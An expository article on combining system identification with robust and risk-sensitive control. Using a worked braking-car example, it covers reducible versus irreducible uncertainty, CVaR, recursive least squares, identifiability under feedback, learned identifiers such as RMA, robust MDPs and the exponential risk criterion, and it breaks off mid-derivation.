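# Combining System Identification with Risk-Sensitive Robust Control

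## Reducible and irreducible uncertainty in control

Control theory studies how to choose the inputs of a system, such as the brakes of a car or the motors of a robot arm, so that the system behaves as its designer wants. Most controllers rely on a model of the system, which contains numbers such as a mass, a coefficient of friction, or the force a motor gives per volt. System identification estimates these numbers from observed inputs and outputs. Robust control treats them as uncertain and looks for the controller with the best worst-case result over a set of possible values. Risk-sensitive control is a milder approach that gives bad outcomes more weight than a plain average would.

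A machine in an unfamiliar environment can usually benefit from both estimation and caution. A robot arm can learn how strongly its motors respond by making a few movements, but it may not learn the width of the peg in its gripper until the peg jams in the hole. Methods that combine system identification with robust or risk-sensitive control estimate the motor strength and act cautiously about the peg's width. They depend on distinguishing what the robot can learn before a failure from what it can't, which differs from the standard distinction between chance and lack of knowledge.

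### Terms

Much of the recent work comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent (the program that makes the decisions) learns from numerical rewards. The state s describes the system at one moment; for a car, it might hold the speed and the distance to an obstacle. An action a is what the agent does next, and a policy π is the rule by which it picks actions. Each action earns a reward r. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, usually with later rewards counting for less:

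G = Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ), where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

The context c is the set of hidden parameters that distinguish one environment from another, such as mass, friction or actuator strength. *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (Xie, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) defines a separate reward function and separate transition probabilities (the chances of reaching each next state from the present one) for every context, while the states and actions stay the same. The agent does not see c and has to infer it from a history, which is the recent run of states, actions and rewards. The contexts it still treats as possible form its uncertainty set, written Ξ. Some methods instead keep a belief, which is a probability distribution over contexts.

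A parameter is identifiable if different values of it would produce different histories under the actions taken. The definition includes the actions because a parameter can have a very clear effect on the data from a rough driver but none on the data from a gentle one.

### Four sources of uncertainty

In an example with invented numbers, a car is travelling at 20 m/s on a flat road towards an obstacle. The driver program is not given the strength of the brakes or the friction coefficient μ of the road ahead, which is equally likely to be 0.2 (roughly ice), 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 (dry tarmac). The car's deceleration is the smaller of what the brakes demand and the most that the road can supply, μg, where g = 9.81 m/s². If the brakes are strong enough to use all the available friction, the stopping distance is v²/(2μg), or about 102, 51, 34 and 25 m for the four values of μ.

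Now the car applies the brakes lightly, enough to decelerate at about 1 m/s². Even the slipperiest road can supply 1.96 m/s², so the resulting history is the same on all four surfaces. It shows the strength of the brakes straight away but gives no information about μ.

Four different things can still make the outcome uncertain.

Noise is the variation that remains even when the agent knows the context exactly. For the car, it might be a gust of wind or scattered gravel. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) describes a taxi navigation system that learns during the day which roads are busy, but this learning never reduces the randomness of traffic lights and pedestrian crossings.

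A controller can identify some parameters, such as brake strength, from a short history. It can also learn which roads are busy in the taxi example, though this takes a longer stretch of driving. In the peg task of Xie and colleagues, the strength of the robot's actions becomes clear after a handful of them.

Other parameters are real, fixed and measurable in principle, but the agent cannot measure them in time or without danger. Xie and colleagues treat the peg's size as such a parameter. Their robot must choose between a near box that takes only small pegs and a far box that takes all sizes, and it cannot learn the size without the trial and error it is trying to avoid. Both problems apply to the friction of the road ahead. Pressing the brake harder, demanding 3 m/s², would distinguish the μ = 0.2 surface from the others by making the tyres slip, but the car would skid. Even then, the car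 would have measured only the friction under its wheels, which may differ from the friction at the obstacle.

The last source is whatever the model leaves out. The formula above assumes a flat road. On a road that drops 5 m in every 100, the distance becomes v²/(2g(μ cos θ − sin θ)), where θ is the angle of the slope. For μ = 0.2 this is about 136 m, a third longer than the flat-road worst case. For μ = 0.8 the slope adds less than 2 m, so tests on a dry road would hardly reveal the omission. Choosing the four values of μ more carefully would not help, because the uncertainty set does not allow the slope to vary. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) uses "ontological" for uncertainty about whether the variables, categories and model class are adequate, and lists older names for much the same thing, including model-form uncertainty, deep uncertainty and Knightian uncertainty.

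| Source | In the braking example | Chance or lack of knowledge | Can the car remove it before it has to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | gusts, gravel | chance | no |
| Parameter identifiable from a short history | brake strength | lack of knowledge | yes, with one light press |
| Parameter out of reach in time or safely | friction of the road ahead | lack of knowledge | no |
| Effect missing from the model | slope | lack of knowledge | no, unless somebody changes the model |

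### Lack of knowledge that the agent cannot remove

Uncertainty due to chance is usually called "aleatoric", and uncertainty due to lack of knowledge is called "epistemic". Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by comparing a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may assign equal probabilities to both answers in each case, but they could look the word up in a dictionary and have no comparable way to settle the toss. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that epistemic uncertainty is the reducible part of the total and aleatoric uncertainty the irreducible part.

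Equating reducible uncertainty with lack of knowledge, and irreducible uncertainty with chance, works when there is time to learn more, but it fails for the car. The car's uncertainty about the road ahead is lack of knowledge, since somebody standing on that road with a friction meter would have none of it, yet the car has to act as though it were irreducible. The equation can also fail in the other direction, when apparent chance turns out to be reducible. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that two classes of object that overlap when measured by one feature may separate cleanly once the learner records a second. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the same point about models, since a richer model that tracks more hidden variables can turn noise into structure. A wheel sensor that counts gravel would do this for the car.

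Engineers had seen this difficulty earlier. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. By this definition, the friction of the road ahead would count as aleatory for the car and epistemic for the highway authority. The definition is consistent, but it makes the terms describe the modeller's prospects of reducing the uncertainty rather than the world.

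Since late 2024, several papers have argued that the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is unsound. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, collect seven schools of thought on what the two terms mean and show that they contradict each other on toy problems. Suppose a learner has narrowed the probability of some event down to two candidates, 0 and 1. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it is measured by how much the remaining candidates disagree, but close to its minimum if it is measured by how many remain. The schools also disagree about the error left when a straight line is fitted to curved data. One calls it aleatoric because more data never shrinks it, while another says it is not aleatoric because a better choice of curve would remove it. Kirchhof and colleagues are concerned with chatbots, where a follow-up question can make irreducible uncertainty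 reducible, but none of these examples depends on that setting. They also cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) in which separate numerical estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. Estimates this closely correlated are of little help in deciding which kind to address.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives the sharpest version of the argument, and the one most relevant to the car. In its example, a learner sees data only at X = 0, where every label is a fair coin flip, but must predict the label at X = 1, which equals a hidden bit J. Observations at X = 0 reveal nothing about J. The field's standard measure of epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information between the hidden quantity and the answer, or how much knowing one would reveal about the other. Here it stays at log 2 (one full bit) however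 many observations the learner makes at X = 0. The label at X = 1 is not random once J is known, and a single observation there would reveal it. By this measure, all of the uncertainty is therefore epistemic, but by the definition, "the part that vanishes with more training data", none of it is. Young concludes that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on what kinds of data one can gather. The old division combines uncertainty that more of the same data removes with uncertainty that only a different source of data removes.

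Light presses made on the current stretch of road give observations at X = 0, while a friction reading radioed back from a car further along would give one at X = 1.

One can object that nobody takes the definition so literally, and that "reducible" has always meant reducible in principle, by some data or other. Young replies that this concedes the point, because reducibility then depends on which data are within reach, and that working systems follow the literal reading anyway whenever they respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more of the data they already have. The reply seems right. The problem also extends to a less extreme case, in which a small share η of the observations comes from the informative place. Young finds that n observations then reduce uncertainty very little until n reaches the order of 1/η. For example, if one observation in a hundred is informative, and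 an informative one matches the hidden bit nine times in ten, the bound implies that at least a quarter of the initial uncertainty remains after 78 observations. The parameter is identifiable in the long run, but a controller with a deadline may have to act before it has enough informative observations.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) offer the most usable replacement in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. They start from a decision and its loss function, and define uncertainty as the loss an agent expects when it takes the best action given its beliefs. For squared error, this is the variance. The reducible part is the expected decrease in this uncertainty after m more observations gathered under a particular policy. Strictly, the split into reducible and irreducible parts takes m to infinity, but they recommend using finite m because real learners never have infinite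 data. In control, m can naturally be read as the number of steps left before the agent must commit to a decision.

In the braking example, the reducible share of the same initial uncertainty ranges from zero to about 90%, depending on the policy and on whether the road ahead resembles the road under the car. The stopping distance has a variance of about 880 m² across the four surfaces. Light braking does not reduce this variance. Braking at 3 m/s² identifies the μ = 0.2 surface if the car is on it, which lowers the expected variance to about 84 m² if the road ahead is similar. If the surfaces are unrelated, the harder braking removes none of the variance and still risks a skid.

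Many researchers still distinguish aleatory from epistemic uncertainty. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, call accurate modelling of both types critical for engineering decisions. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating classifiers, describes epistemic uncertainty as shrinking with more training data and notes that measuring new features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. The distinction is worth keeping because, as Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen stress, lack of knowledge makes random events depend on one another. Suppose that noise independently adds or subtracts 10 m from a car's stopping distance at each stop. Over ten stops, its average effect is typically about 3 m. But ten stops on the same road share one friction coefficient, so a car that brakes as if μ = 0.4 when it is actually 0.2 will overshoot by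 51 m every time. An analyst who treats the unknown friction as independent noise at each stop will badly underestimate the chance of repeated failures.

The critics have shown that "epistemic" does not mean "reducible", but not that chance and ignorance are the same thing. It therefore makes sense to record whether uncertainty is reducible separately from whether it is epistemic or aleatory, as some engineering standards already do. *Surveying Uncertainty Representation* (2025), a survey of models for cyber-physical systems (machines under software control), describes one scheme that grades uncertainty as fully reducible, partially reducible or irreducible, and records its nature, epistemic or aleatory, separately. For a controller, uncertainty is reducible if the controller can remove it with the time and actions it has. All other uncertainty is irreducible for that controller, whether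 it comes from a gust of wind or from not knowing a fact about the road that a person could look up.

### Weighing what remains: CVaR and the four positions

An agent needs a way to score policies under uncertainty it cannot remove. The plain average of the four stopping distances is about 53 m, and the worst case is 102 m. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome over the worst fraction α of cases, so it moves from the worst case to the plain average as α increases. For α = ½, CVaR is the average over the two slippery surfaces, about 76 m.

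The exact definition, in the form that Rigter and colleagues use, concerns a return Z, where higher is better (for the car, Z is minus the stopping distance). The value at risk VaRᵤ(Z) is the smallest number z for which the probability of Z ≤ z is at least u. Then

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaRᵤ(Z) du.

The integral matters when the worst share α includes only part of a case. With α = 0.3, the worst 30% includes all of the μ = 0.2 case and a fifth of the μ = 0.4 case, so the result is (0.25 × 101.9 + 0.05 × 51.0)/0.3, or about 93 m. With α = 1, the formula gives the plain average. For any α of ¼ or less, it gives the worst case, since no case in the example has a probability below ¼. An equivalent definition replaces the worst share with an adversary who may reweight the outcomes within a limit.

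The uncertainty an agent guards against depends on the quantity to which CVaR is applied. Xie and colleagues apply it to contexts, averaging the policy's expected return over the environments where it does worst, so noise within each environment cancels out. Rigter and colleagues apply it to the total return, which covers both unknown parameters and noise. In the car example with the earlier noise of ±10 m, the two versions differ by less than a metre for α = ½, rounded to 76 m for contexts and 77 m for total returns. For α = ⅛, the version over contexts gives 102 m, while the version over total returns gives 112 m because it combines the icy road with unfavourable noise. A designer who cares about rare disasters therefore has to decide whether to guard against noise as well as unknown parameters.

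CVaR also does not guarantee safety. If μ turns out to be 0.2, a car that starts to brake 76 m from the obstacle will hit it.

Researchers hold four different positions on what the car should do. The contrast between them is clearer if we also assume that the brakes may be so worn that they slow the car at only 1.5 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 133 m on all four surfaces.

Under certainty equivalence, the car treats its best estimate as the truth. With sound brakes and an average μ of 0.5, it starts to brake at 41 m, which is too late on two of the four surfaces. The average distance needed is 53 m, because distance grows faster than friction falls, so even an unbiased estimate of μ gives too short a distance. A single policy designed to cover every combination of brakes and roads starts to brake at 133 m, even when the brakes are new. The car can instead identify the state of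 its brakes and stay robust to the remaining uncertainty. It presses the brakes lightly, finds that they are sound, and starts to brake at 102 m, or at a shorter distance if it uses a CVaR criterion and accepts the added risk. The car can also brake hard early to learn the friction, while it still has room to recover from a skid, because that knowledge may be worth more than the comfort and time lost to the test.

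## Identifying the parameters and trusting the estimate

Certainty equivalence splits a hard problem into two easier ones: designing the best controller for known parameters, and finding estimates to substitute for the true values. *Adaptive Control* (2024) tentatively traces the approach to Kalman's 1958 work on digital process control, and attributes the name "self-tuning" to Åström and Wittenmark in 1973. Researchers did not prove that such controllers stay stable, even under ideal conditions, until the end of the 1970s.

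Estimation and control are hard to analyse together because the controller's inputs shape the data behind the next estimate, which then changes the inputs. According to *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021), this makes the combined problem so nonlinear that designers start from a controller that is stable rather than optimal. *The Adaptive LQ Regulator* (2019) calls it a "fortuitous occurrence" when substituting estimates for the true values turns out to be optimal or stable. The substitution is optimal if a linear system has known coefficients and a quadratic cost, and only its state is uncertain. When the coefficients themselves are uncertain, it usually worsens performance, and the case for it depends on how much.

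### Least squares, one observation at a time

Suppose an engineer wants to know how many newtons a motor produces per volt. She models each force measurement as y = φᵀθ + noise, where θ holds the unknown parameters (here just one) and φ holds the known quantities that multiply them (here the voltage). The least-squares estimate θ̂ minimizes the sum of squared differences between y and φᵀθ̂.

A controller that acts a hundred times a second has no time to redo the whole sum at every step. Recursive least squares reaches the same answer by updating the previous estimate. Goel, Bruce and Bernstein (2020), in *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

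Pₖ₊₁⁻¹ = λPₖ⁻¹ + φₖφₖᵀ

θ̂ₖ₊₁ = θ̂ₖ + Pₖ₊₁φₖ(yₖ − φₖᵀθ̂ₖ)

The first line adds up the evidence so far, and the bracketed term in the second is the latest prediction error. When P is large, there is little evidence, so the estimate changes a lot in response to an error.

Suppose the motor gives 5 N per volt, and the engineer starts with a guess of 2, which she weights the same as a one-volt test (P₀ = 1). With λ = 1 and no noise, a one-volt test moves the estimate halfway to the true value, to 3.5. A second one-volt test moves it a third of the remaining distance, to 4. A three-volt test then adds nine units of evidence to the existing three, and the estimate rises to 4.75.

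The forgetting factor λ discounts old data, which helps when parameters drift. Goel and colleagues report that users typically find a suitable value between 0.99 and 0.9999 by trial and error. These values correspond to memories of roughly 100 to 10,000 observations, so the choice matters.

### Information and excitation

Fisher information measures how sharply the data separate one parameter value from another. For Gaussian noise with variance σ², it is the matrix

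M = (1/σ²) Σ φₖφₖᵀ,

and its inverse is the smallest covariance that an unbiased estimate can have. The three motor tests contribute 1 + 1 + 9 = 11, so if the noise had a standard deviation of 1 N, the estimate could not have a standard error below about 0.30 N per volt. The squares explain why one three-volt test is worth nine one-volt tests.

With several parameters, the information matrix can be large in some directions and zero in others. Gevers, Bazanella and colleagues distinguish two causes of a zero in *Identification and the information matrix*. The first is a model whose parameters can't be determined separately from any input. In an exercise from Uppsala University, two systems are connected in series, and multiplying one by a constant while dividing the other by it leaves the output unchanged, so no input can reveal their individual gains. The second cause is an experiment that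 doesn't excite the system enough, as when light braking gives no information about friction.

The best input depends on the parameter being estimated. For a first-order system with an unknown time constant τ, *Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) gives a single sine wave at frequency 1/τ as the most informative test. If the engineer instead describes the same system by its response to a short pulse, the most informative input is white noise. Choosing the sine wave's frequency requires knowing τ, which the test is meant to measure, so in practice engineers begin with a rough experiment and use its estimate to design a better one.

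Persistent excitation is the requirement that the information keeps arriving. Goel and colleagues define it by a window length N and two positive numbers ε and L such that, from every starting time j,

εI ≤ Σᵢ₌ⱼʲ⁺ᴺ φᵢφᵢᵀ ≤ LI.

The lower bound means that every window contains at least ε of evidence in every direction of parameter space. A sine wave can meet this condition for two parameters, and white noise can meet it for any number. *Forward-looking persistent excitation in model predictive control* (2020) proves that if the data are persistently exciting and the disturbances are bounded, the estimate from recursive least squares with forgetting converges exponentially to a neighbourhood of the true parameters whose size depends on the disturbance.

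Goel and colleagues also give an example where excitation stops. The input is a sum of three sine waves for 2,500 steps and constant afterwards. With λ = 0.9, the evidence in one direction fades to zero because the algorithm keeps discounting old data there and nothing replaces them. P then grows without limit, and a little noise can throw the estimate far off. They propose forgetting only in directions where new information is coming in.

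In the same noise-free setting, they prove that the prediction error goes to zero even if the data are not persistently exciting, so accurate predictions do not guarantee accurate parameters.

### How feedback hides a parameter

Ordinary feedback can produce this kind of accurate prediction from wrong parameters. Take a system x⁺ = ax + bu, where x is the present deviation from a target, x⁺ the next one and u the correction. If the controller always applies u = −kx, then

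x⁺ = (a − bk)x.

The data now determine only a − bk. Raising b by some amount and a by k times that amount leaves every prediction unchanged, so the information matrix is zero in that direction. Recursive least squares still returns a value for each parameter because the starting guess supplies the information missing from the data. Deriving this result is another of the Uppsala exercises. *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop* (Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung, 1975) gives the exact conditions under which a system with one input and one output remains identifiable under fixed linear feedback with no external signal.

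Identifiability can be restored in several ways. A more complex controller helps, since a correction that also depends on the previous deviation is no longer proportional to the present one. Gevers and colleagues work out how the external excitation still needed depends on the controller's complexity. In an example from *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025), the two process parameters become identifiable again if the engineer knows the controller's gain and an outside signal excites the loop. Sometimes an experiment can probe only part of a system, and *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (2026) characterises that part, which it calls the visible subspace.

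The most direct way to estimate b is to add a random wobble to the input. If the wobble has standard deviation ρ and the noise has standard deviation σ, the standard error of b after n steps is about σ/(ρ√n). With a wobble a tenth the size of the noise, the standard error is 1 after 100 steps and 0.1 after 10,000. If the true b is 1, the estimate from the first 100 steps is therefore close to useless.

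How much the hidden parameter matters depends on the controller's objective. Suppose a = b = 1 and the controller has been using k = ⅓, so each step shrinks the deviation to two thirds of its previous size. Suppose also that least squares has returned the wrong pair a = 0.75, b = 0.25, which fits these data perfectly.

A controller designed to remove the whole deviation in one step will now set k = 0.75/0.25 = 3, and a deviation of 1 m will become −2 m instead of zero. If there is a wall at 1.5 m, the system will hit it. Otherwise, the new gain provides a second equation, a − 3b = −2. Combined with the old one, it gives a = b = 1, and the next step removes the deviation.

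By contrast, if a controller is designed to minimise the sum of x² + u², its best gain for the wrong pair is exactly ⅓. With this gain, the wrong pair correctly predicts that the deviation will shrink to two thirds of its value at each step, so the prediction error is always zero and the estimate never changes. Starting from x = 1, the sum is 2 every time, 24% more than the roughly 1.62 given by the best gain for the true system.

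Smaller errors do much less harm. A gain nearly a fifth below the best one raises the cost by only 3% here. More generally, theorems for linear systems with quadratic costs show that once the estimate is close enough, the loss falls with the square of the estimation error.

### Good control without good estimates

The strongest theoretical case for certainty equivalence is that a controller may never need the parameters that can't be identified under feedback. *Control and Identification in Least-Squares Self-Tuning Regulation with Unknown Input Gain* (Liu, 2026) proves such a result for the regulator that Åström and Wittenmark introduced. The regulator estimates all its coefficients by ordinary least squares and chooses each input so that the predicted output equals the reference, its target value. It doesn't perturb the input to improve the estimates, and it makes no allowance for error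 in them.

Liu shows that the controller's average squared tracking error converges to the noise variance, σ², which is the lowest a controller with perfect knowledge could achieve. The cumulative error above that minimum grows only logarithmically with time. For two unknown coefficients and a reference of zero, it approaches σ² log n, where n is the number of steps. If that formula already held at 10,000 steps, the total excess would be about 9σ², compared with 10,000σ² from the noise itself.

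The control can be excellent even when the coefficient estimates are poor. In the worst case, the squared error of the full set of coefficients shrinks at a rate close to 1/log n, where n is the number of observations, so halving the error requires squaring n, for example from 10,000 to 100 million. The ratios of the coefficients to the input gain converge at nearly 1/n, and the control law uses only these ratios when the reference is zero. If the reference keeps moving the output away from zero, the common scale of the coefficients can be estimated too, and the full estimate then converges about as fast as the ratios.

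Liu also gives a case in which the regulator learns nothing. If the system is y = bu + noise and the target is zero, the best input is zero, so the regulator applies zero forever and its estimate of b stays at the starting guess. This control is optimal, but if the target changes to 1 when b is 1 and the estimate is 0.1, the regulator will apply an input of 10, and the output will be about ten times the target before the next update.

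These are limit theorems, so they don't bound how badly the controller can perform in the early steps. They also assume constant coefficients, a known bound on the model's order, an estimated gain that is never zero, and a system whose input response has a stable inverse. Adaptive controllers have failed badly when such assumptions were violated. When the assumptions hold, though, Liu's result answers the objection that an agent must know its parameters before it can act well on them.

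### Learning to identify in simulation

A walking robot has no simple linear model, and a designer cannot write down the best controller for each context. *Preparing for the Unknown* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2017) uses neural networks for both the estimator and the controller in certainty equivalence. Reinforcement learning trains a universal policy π(s, c), which receives the true context c as an extra input, in a simulator that repeatedly samples new contexts. An identification network then learns to predict c from the current state and the previous three states and actions by minimising the squared error. At run time, the policy receives this prediction instead of the true context.

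The first version worked badly because Yu and colleagues had trained the identifier only on runs in which the policy received the correct context and behaved competently. In use, one wrong prediction made the policy move oddly, which produced a history unlike any in the training data and made the next prediction worse. They fixed this by generating new runs with the identifier's own predictions and retraining it on them. After five rounds, the combined system performed nearly as well as the policy that received the true context.

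They tested it on four simulated tasks: balancing a double pendulum with an off-centre mass, throwing a block of unknown weight to a height of 2 m, hopping on a floor of unknown friction, and swinging up a pole of unknown length with an unknown weight on its tip. In one hopping test, the friction changed partway along the track. The identifier detected the change, even though friction was constant in each of its training runs. A policy with its friction input fixed at the old value did worse.

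More surprisingly, with poles and weights up to about twice the largest in training, the policy clearly performed better with estimated parameters than with the true ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that the identifier had learned to vary its output over time and so switch between behaviours the policy already had. If so, its estimates helped the policy without being accurate. The researchers did not test the method on a real robot, and they call identifying many parameters at once an unsolved challenge.

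*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) builds on the idea that an estimate only has to be useful. Its method, rapid motor adaptation, uses teacher–student training, in which a teacher policy learns with information that only a simulator can provide and a student learns to do without it. The teacher receives 17 context numbers covering the payload and its position, the strength of 12 motors, the friction and the terrain height. A network compresses these into an encoding z of eight numbers, and reinforcement learning trains this network together with the walking policy. The student then learns to reproduce z from the last half-second of states and actions, again on runs in which the walking policy acts on the student's own predictions.

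The encoding removes some of the identifiability problem. The student doesn't have to separate two parameters that have the same effect on everything the robot can sense, and z can leave out details that don't affect the right action. Training took about 27 hours on a desktop computer with one graphics card. On the robot, the walking policy acts 100 times a second and the student updates z 10 times a second.

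Kumar and colleagues compared the method with several alternatives in simulation, redrawing the context about once every 100 steps from ranges slightly wider than those in training:

| Policy | Information about the context | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | true context, encoded | 76.2% |
| Rapid motor adaptation | encoding inferred from half a second of history | 73.5% |
| Domain randomization | none | 62.4% |
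| Explicit identification | estimates of the context numbers themselves | 56.5% |
| Adaptation switched off | none, in a policy trained to use it | 52.1% |
| Encoding tuned on fresh trial runs | 40,000 samples from the test environment | 41.7% |

The student scored less than three percentage points below the teacher, so better inference could have improved the result only slightly in this test. Explicit identification, essentially the approach of Yu and colleagues, did worse than a single policy with no information about its context. Kumar and colleagues conclude that estimating the parameters themselves is difficult and unnecessary.

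They then ran the policy without further tuning on the A1, a 12 kg four-legged robot. It carried loads of up to its own weight, crossed an oily patch with plastic-wrapped feet in 90% of runs, and walked down a set of stairs in 70% of trials, although training had included no stairs. The robot rarely fell with adaptation switched off and more than 8 kg on its back, but it did not move forward. Most indoor figures come from five trials. On hardware, Kumar and colleagues compared their method only with the manufacturer's controller and their own policy without adaptation, to avoid damaging the robot. The 11-point advantage over domain randomization was therefore measured only in simulation.

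### An average that looks like a measurement

Results like these are most of the practical case for certainty equivalence. A policy that covers every context at once is needlessly cautious when a danger is absent, as when the car began braking at 133 m with new brakes. Trusting the estimate avoids this excess caution. It also takes little computation, since the controller plans for one system instead of many and recursive least squares needs only a few matrix products per step. Mistakes need not last long when half a second of new history is enough to replace the estimate.

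All of this depends on the mistake showing up in the history before it does harm. On the oily patch, the student's encoding changed when the robot began to slip. Waiting for a slip is a reasonable way to measure friction for a four-legged robot, which can recover from one, but a car approaching an obstacle may not be able to recover in time.

Until the slip occurs, the policy gets no indication that information is missing. A network trained to minimise squared error learns to output the average of the contexts that fit the history, E[c | history]. In the braking example, light braking fits all four surfaces equally well, so an ideal identifier would output a friction coefficient of 0.5, just as it would after a test that had measured 0.5 precisely. The policy would start to brake at 41 m in both cases, which is safe only after the measurement. Compressing the context into z doesn't help,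 because the right action depends on friction, so the encoding has to retain it. The student will then average the encodings for ice and dry tarmac, and the result need not correspond to any real surface.

The policy could in principle learn to be cautious about such averages if it were trained on them. But both methods train the policy on true contexts first and the identifier afterwards, so the policy never acts on a bad estimate during training. It also has no incentive to brake slightly harder to learn about the road, because the true context is always supplied.

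Recursive least squares has the advantage that its matrix P stays large in any direction the data have not explored, at least without forgetting, so a controller could use P as a warning. A certainty-equivalent controller uses only θ̂ and ignores P. Learned identifiers can produce a similar warning. Farid and Sakr (2021), in *Few-Shot System Identification for Reinforcement Learning*, train a network that turns a short history into a mean and a variance for the system's dynamics, rather than a single value, but the variance makes a difference only if the controller uses it.

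## Preparing in advance for the whole range of environments

A controller that doesn't estimate its environment can't fail because of a wrong estimate. The car that always starts to brake at 133 m doesn't use its history, yet it stops in time on all four surfaces, whether its brakes are new or worn. Robust control makes this a design method in which the engineer optimises the controller once for the worst case over an uncertainty set and leaves it unchanged in service.

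The guarantee holds from the start, before any data have arrived, which matters most when a single mistake ends the run. An inspector can also check it beforehand, because the controller will not change after she tests it. With an adaptive controller, she would have to consider every history that might change it.

The set can itself be built from data. If the method for building it captures the true system with probability 95%, the resulting policy achieves at least its computed worst-case return with probability 95% or more, because the true return can fall below that worst case only if the true system lies outside the set. Grand-Clément (2026) sets this result as an exercise in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*.

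### The min–max problem

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present state and action. In a robust MDP, the engineer knows only that the transition probabilities P lie in a set 𝒫, and solves

max_π min_{P ∈ 𝒫} R(π, P),

where R is the expected return. It is a game in which the engineer picks a policy and an imaginary opponent, nature, replies with the worst P.

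In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent comes back to the same junction every second step. One road leads to a state with a reward of 1 and the other to a state with a reward of 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If it did, its return would be 4.74 with a discount factor of 0.9. An agent that ignores its history can guarantee at most half of that, 2.37, by tossing a coin at every visit. An agent that uses its history can toss the coin once, see where the road leads, and take the good road from then on, which guarantees 4.29, the most any policy can.

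So a worst-case criterion doesn't rule out learning, but it is hard to compute with. For a general set, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm avoids explosive growth in computing time on large problems. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) notes that this is true even when the set is a convex polyhedron, which is usually easy to optimise over. Grand-Clément's proof encodes in such a set the well-known hard problem of deciding whether a round trip through a network can visit every point exactly once.

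### What nature may choose

The problem becomes tractable if nature can choose the transitions out of each state without regard to its choices elsewhere. Researchers call such sets s-rectangular. If the set also contains every mixture of its members, the best guaranteed return v(s) from each state solves a robust Bellman equation:

v(s) = max_π min_{P ∈ 𝒫} Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [r(s,a,s′) + γv(s′)].

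A computer can start from any guess for v and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest possible error by γ, so with γ = 0.9 it takes 44 rounds to bring the error down to 1% of its starting size.

An older and stronger assumption lets nature choose separately for each state and action. *The Geometry of Robust Value Functions* (2022) credits it to Iyengar (2005) and to Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), and the weaker one to Wiesemann and colleagues (2013). The stronger assumption is convenient because the planner only has to choose the action with the best worst case, and never needs to randomise. But tractability doesn't require it. Grand-Clément proves that, for sets containing all mixtures of their members, the equation gives the right answer for every reward function, starting point and discount factor exactly when the set is s-rectangular.

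Both assumptions can make the agent's prospects look worse than they are. At the junction, adding mixtures to the set lets nature make each road good with probability ½ at every visit. The agent then learns nothing useful from the history, and the guarantee falls from 4.29 to 2.37. If nature may also choose separately for each action, it can make both roads lead to the worthless state, and the guarantee falls to zero.

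A hidden context usually violates the rectangularity assumption, because the same parameter affects many states at once. Suppose a car has tyres of an unknown compound and must cross a cold stretch of road and then a hot one. Soft tyres would slow the car by 10 seconds on the hot stretch, and hard tyres would slow it by 10 seconds on the cold stretch, so it loses 10 seconds either way. A rectangular set allows the worse compound on each stretch, so the computed worst-case loss is 20 seconds.

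Enlarging the set until it is rectangular is safe, since the worst case over a larger set can't be better. But it removes the reason to learn, because if the tyres may differ on every stretch, their behaviour on the first gives no information about the second. This is why an s-rectangular set that contains all its mixtures always has a best policy that doesn't depend on history.

The general hardness result has exceptions. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that it does not cover uncertainty sets that limit the total deviation from a nominal model, measured by an Lp norm. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes another class, in which every transition is a known mixture of a few uncertain factors. For this class, a planner can evaluate policies as though nature chose separately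 for each state and action. Grand-Clément adds that this works only when rewards do not depend on the next state, and that otherwise the problem is NP-hard even with a single factor.

### The exponential criterion

The most widely used risk-sensitive criterion is an exponential one, which *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) traces, along with the name, to a 1972 paper by Howard and Matheson. For a total cost J, the controller minimises

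(1/θ) log E[exp(θJ)], with θ > 0.

Because the exponential grows fast, a few large costs can dominate the average. For small θ, the criterion is close to the mean plus θ/2 times the variance. As θ grows, it approaches the worst case. With θ = 0.02 per metre, the criterion is 63 m for the four stopping distances in the braking example, compared with an average of 53 m and a worst case of 102 m.

The formula contains no opponent and no uncertainty set, yet it is equivalent to a game against nature. Let P now be the designer's probabilities for the outcomes, and let nature replace them with any other probabilities Q, at a price. The price depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[log(Q/P)], which is zero when Q equals P and grows as they separate. The claim is that

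(1/θ) log E_P[exp(θJ)] = sup_Q { E_Q[J] − KL(Q‖P)/θ }.

To derive it, define a tilted distribution that raises the probability of each outcome according to its cost:

Q\*(x) = P(x) exp(θJ(x)) / E_P[exp(θJ)].

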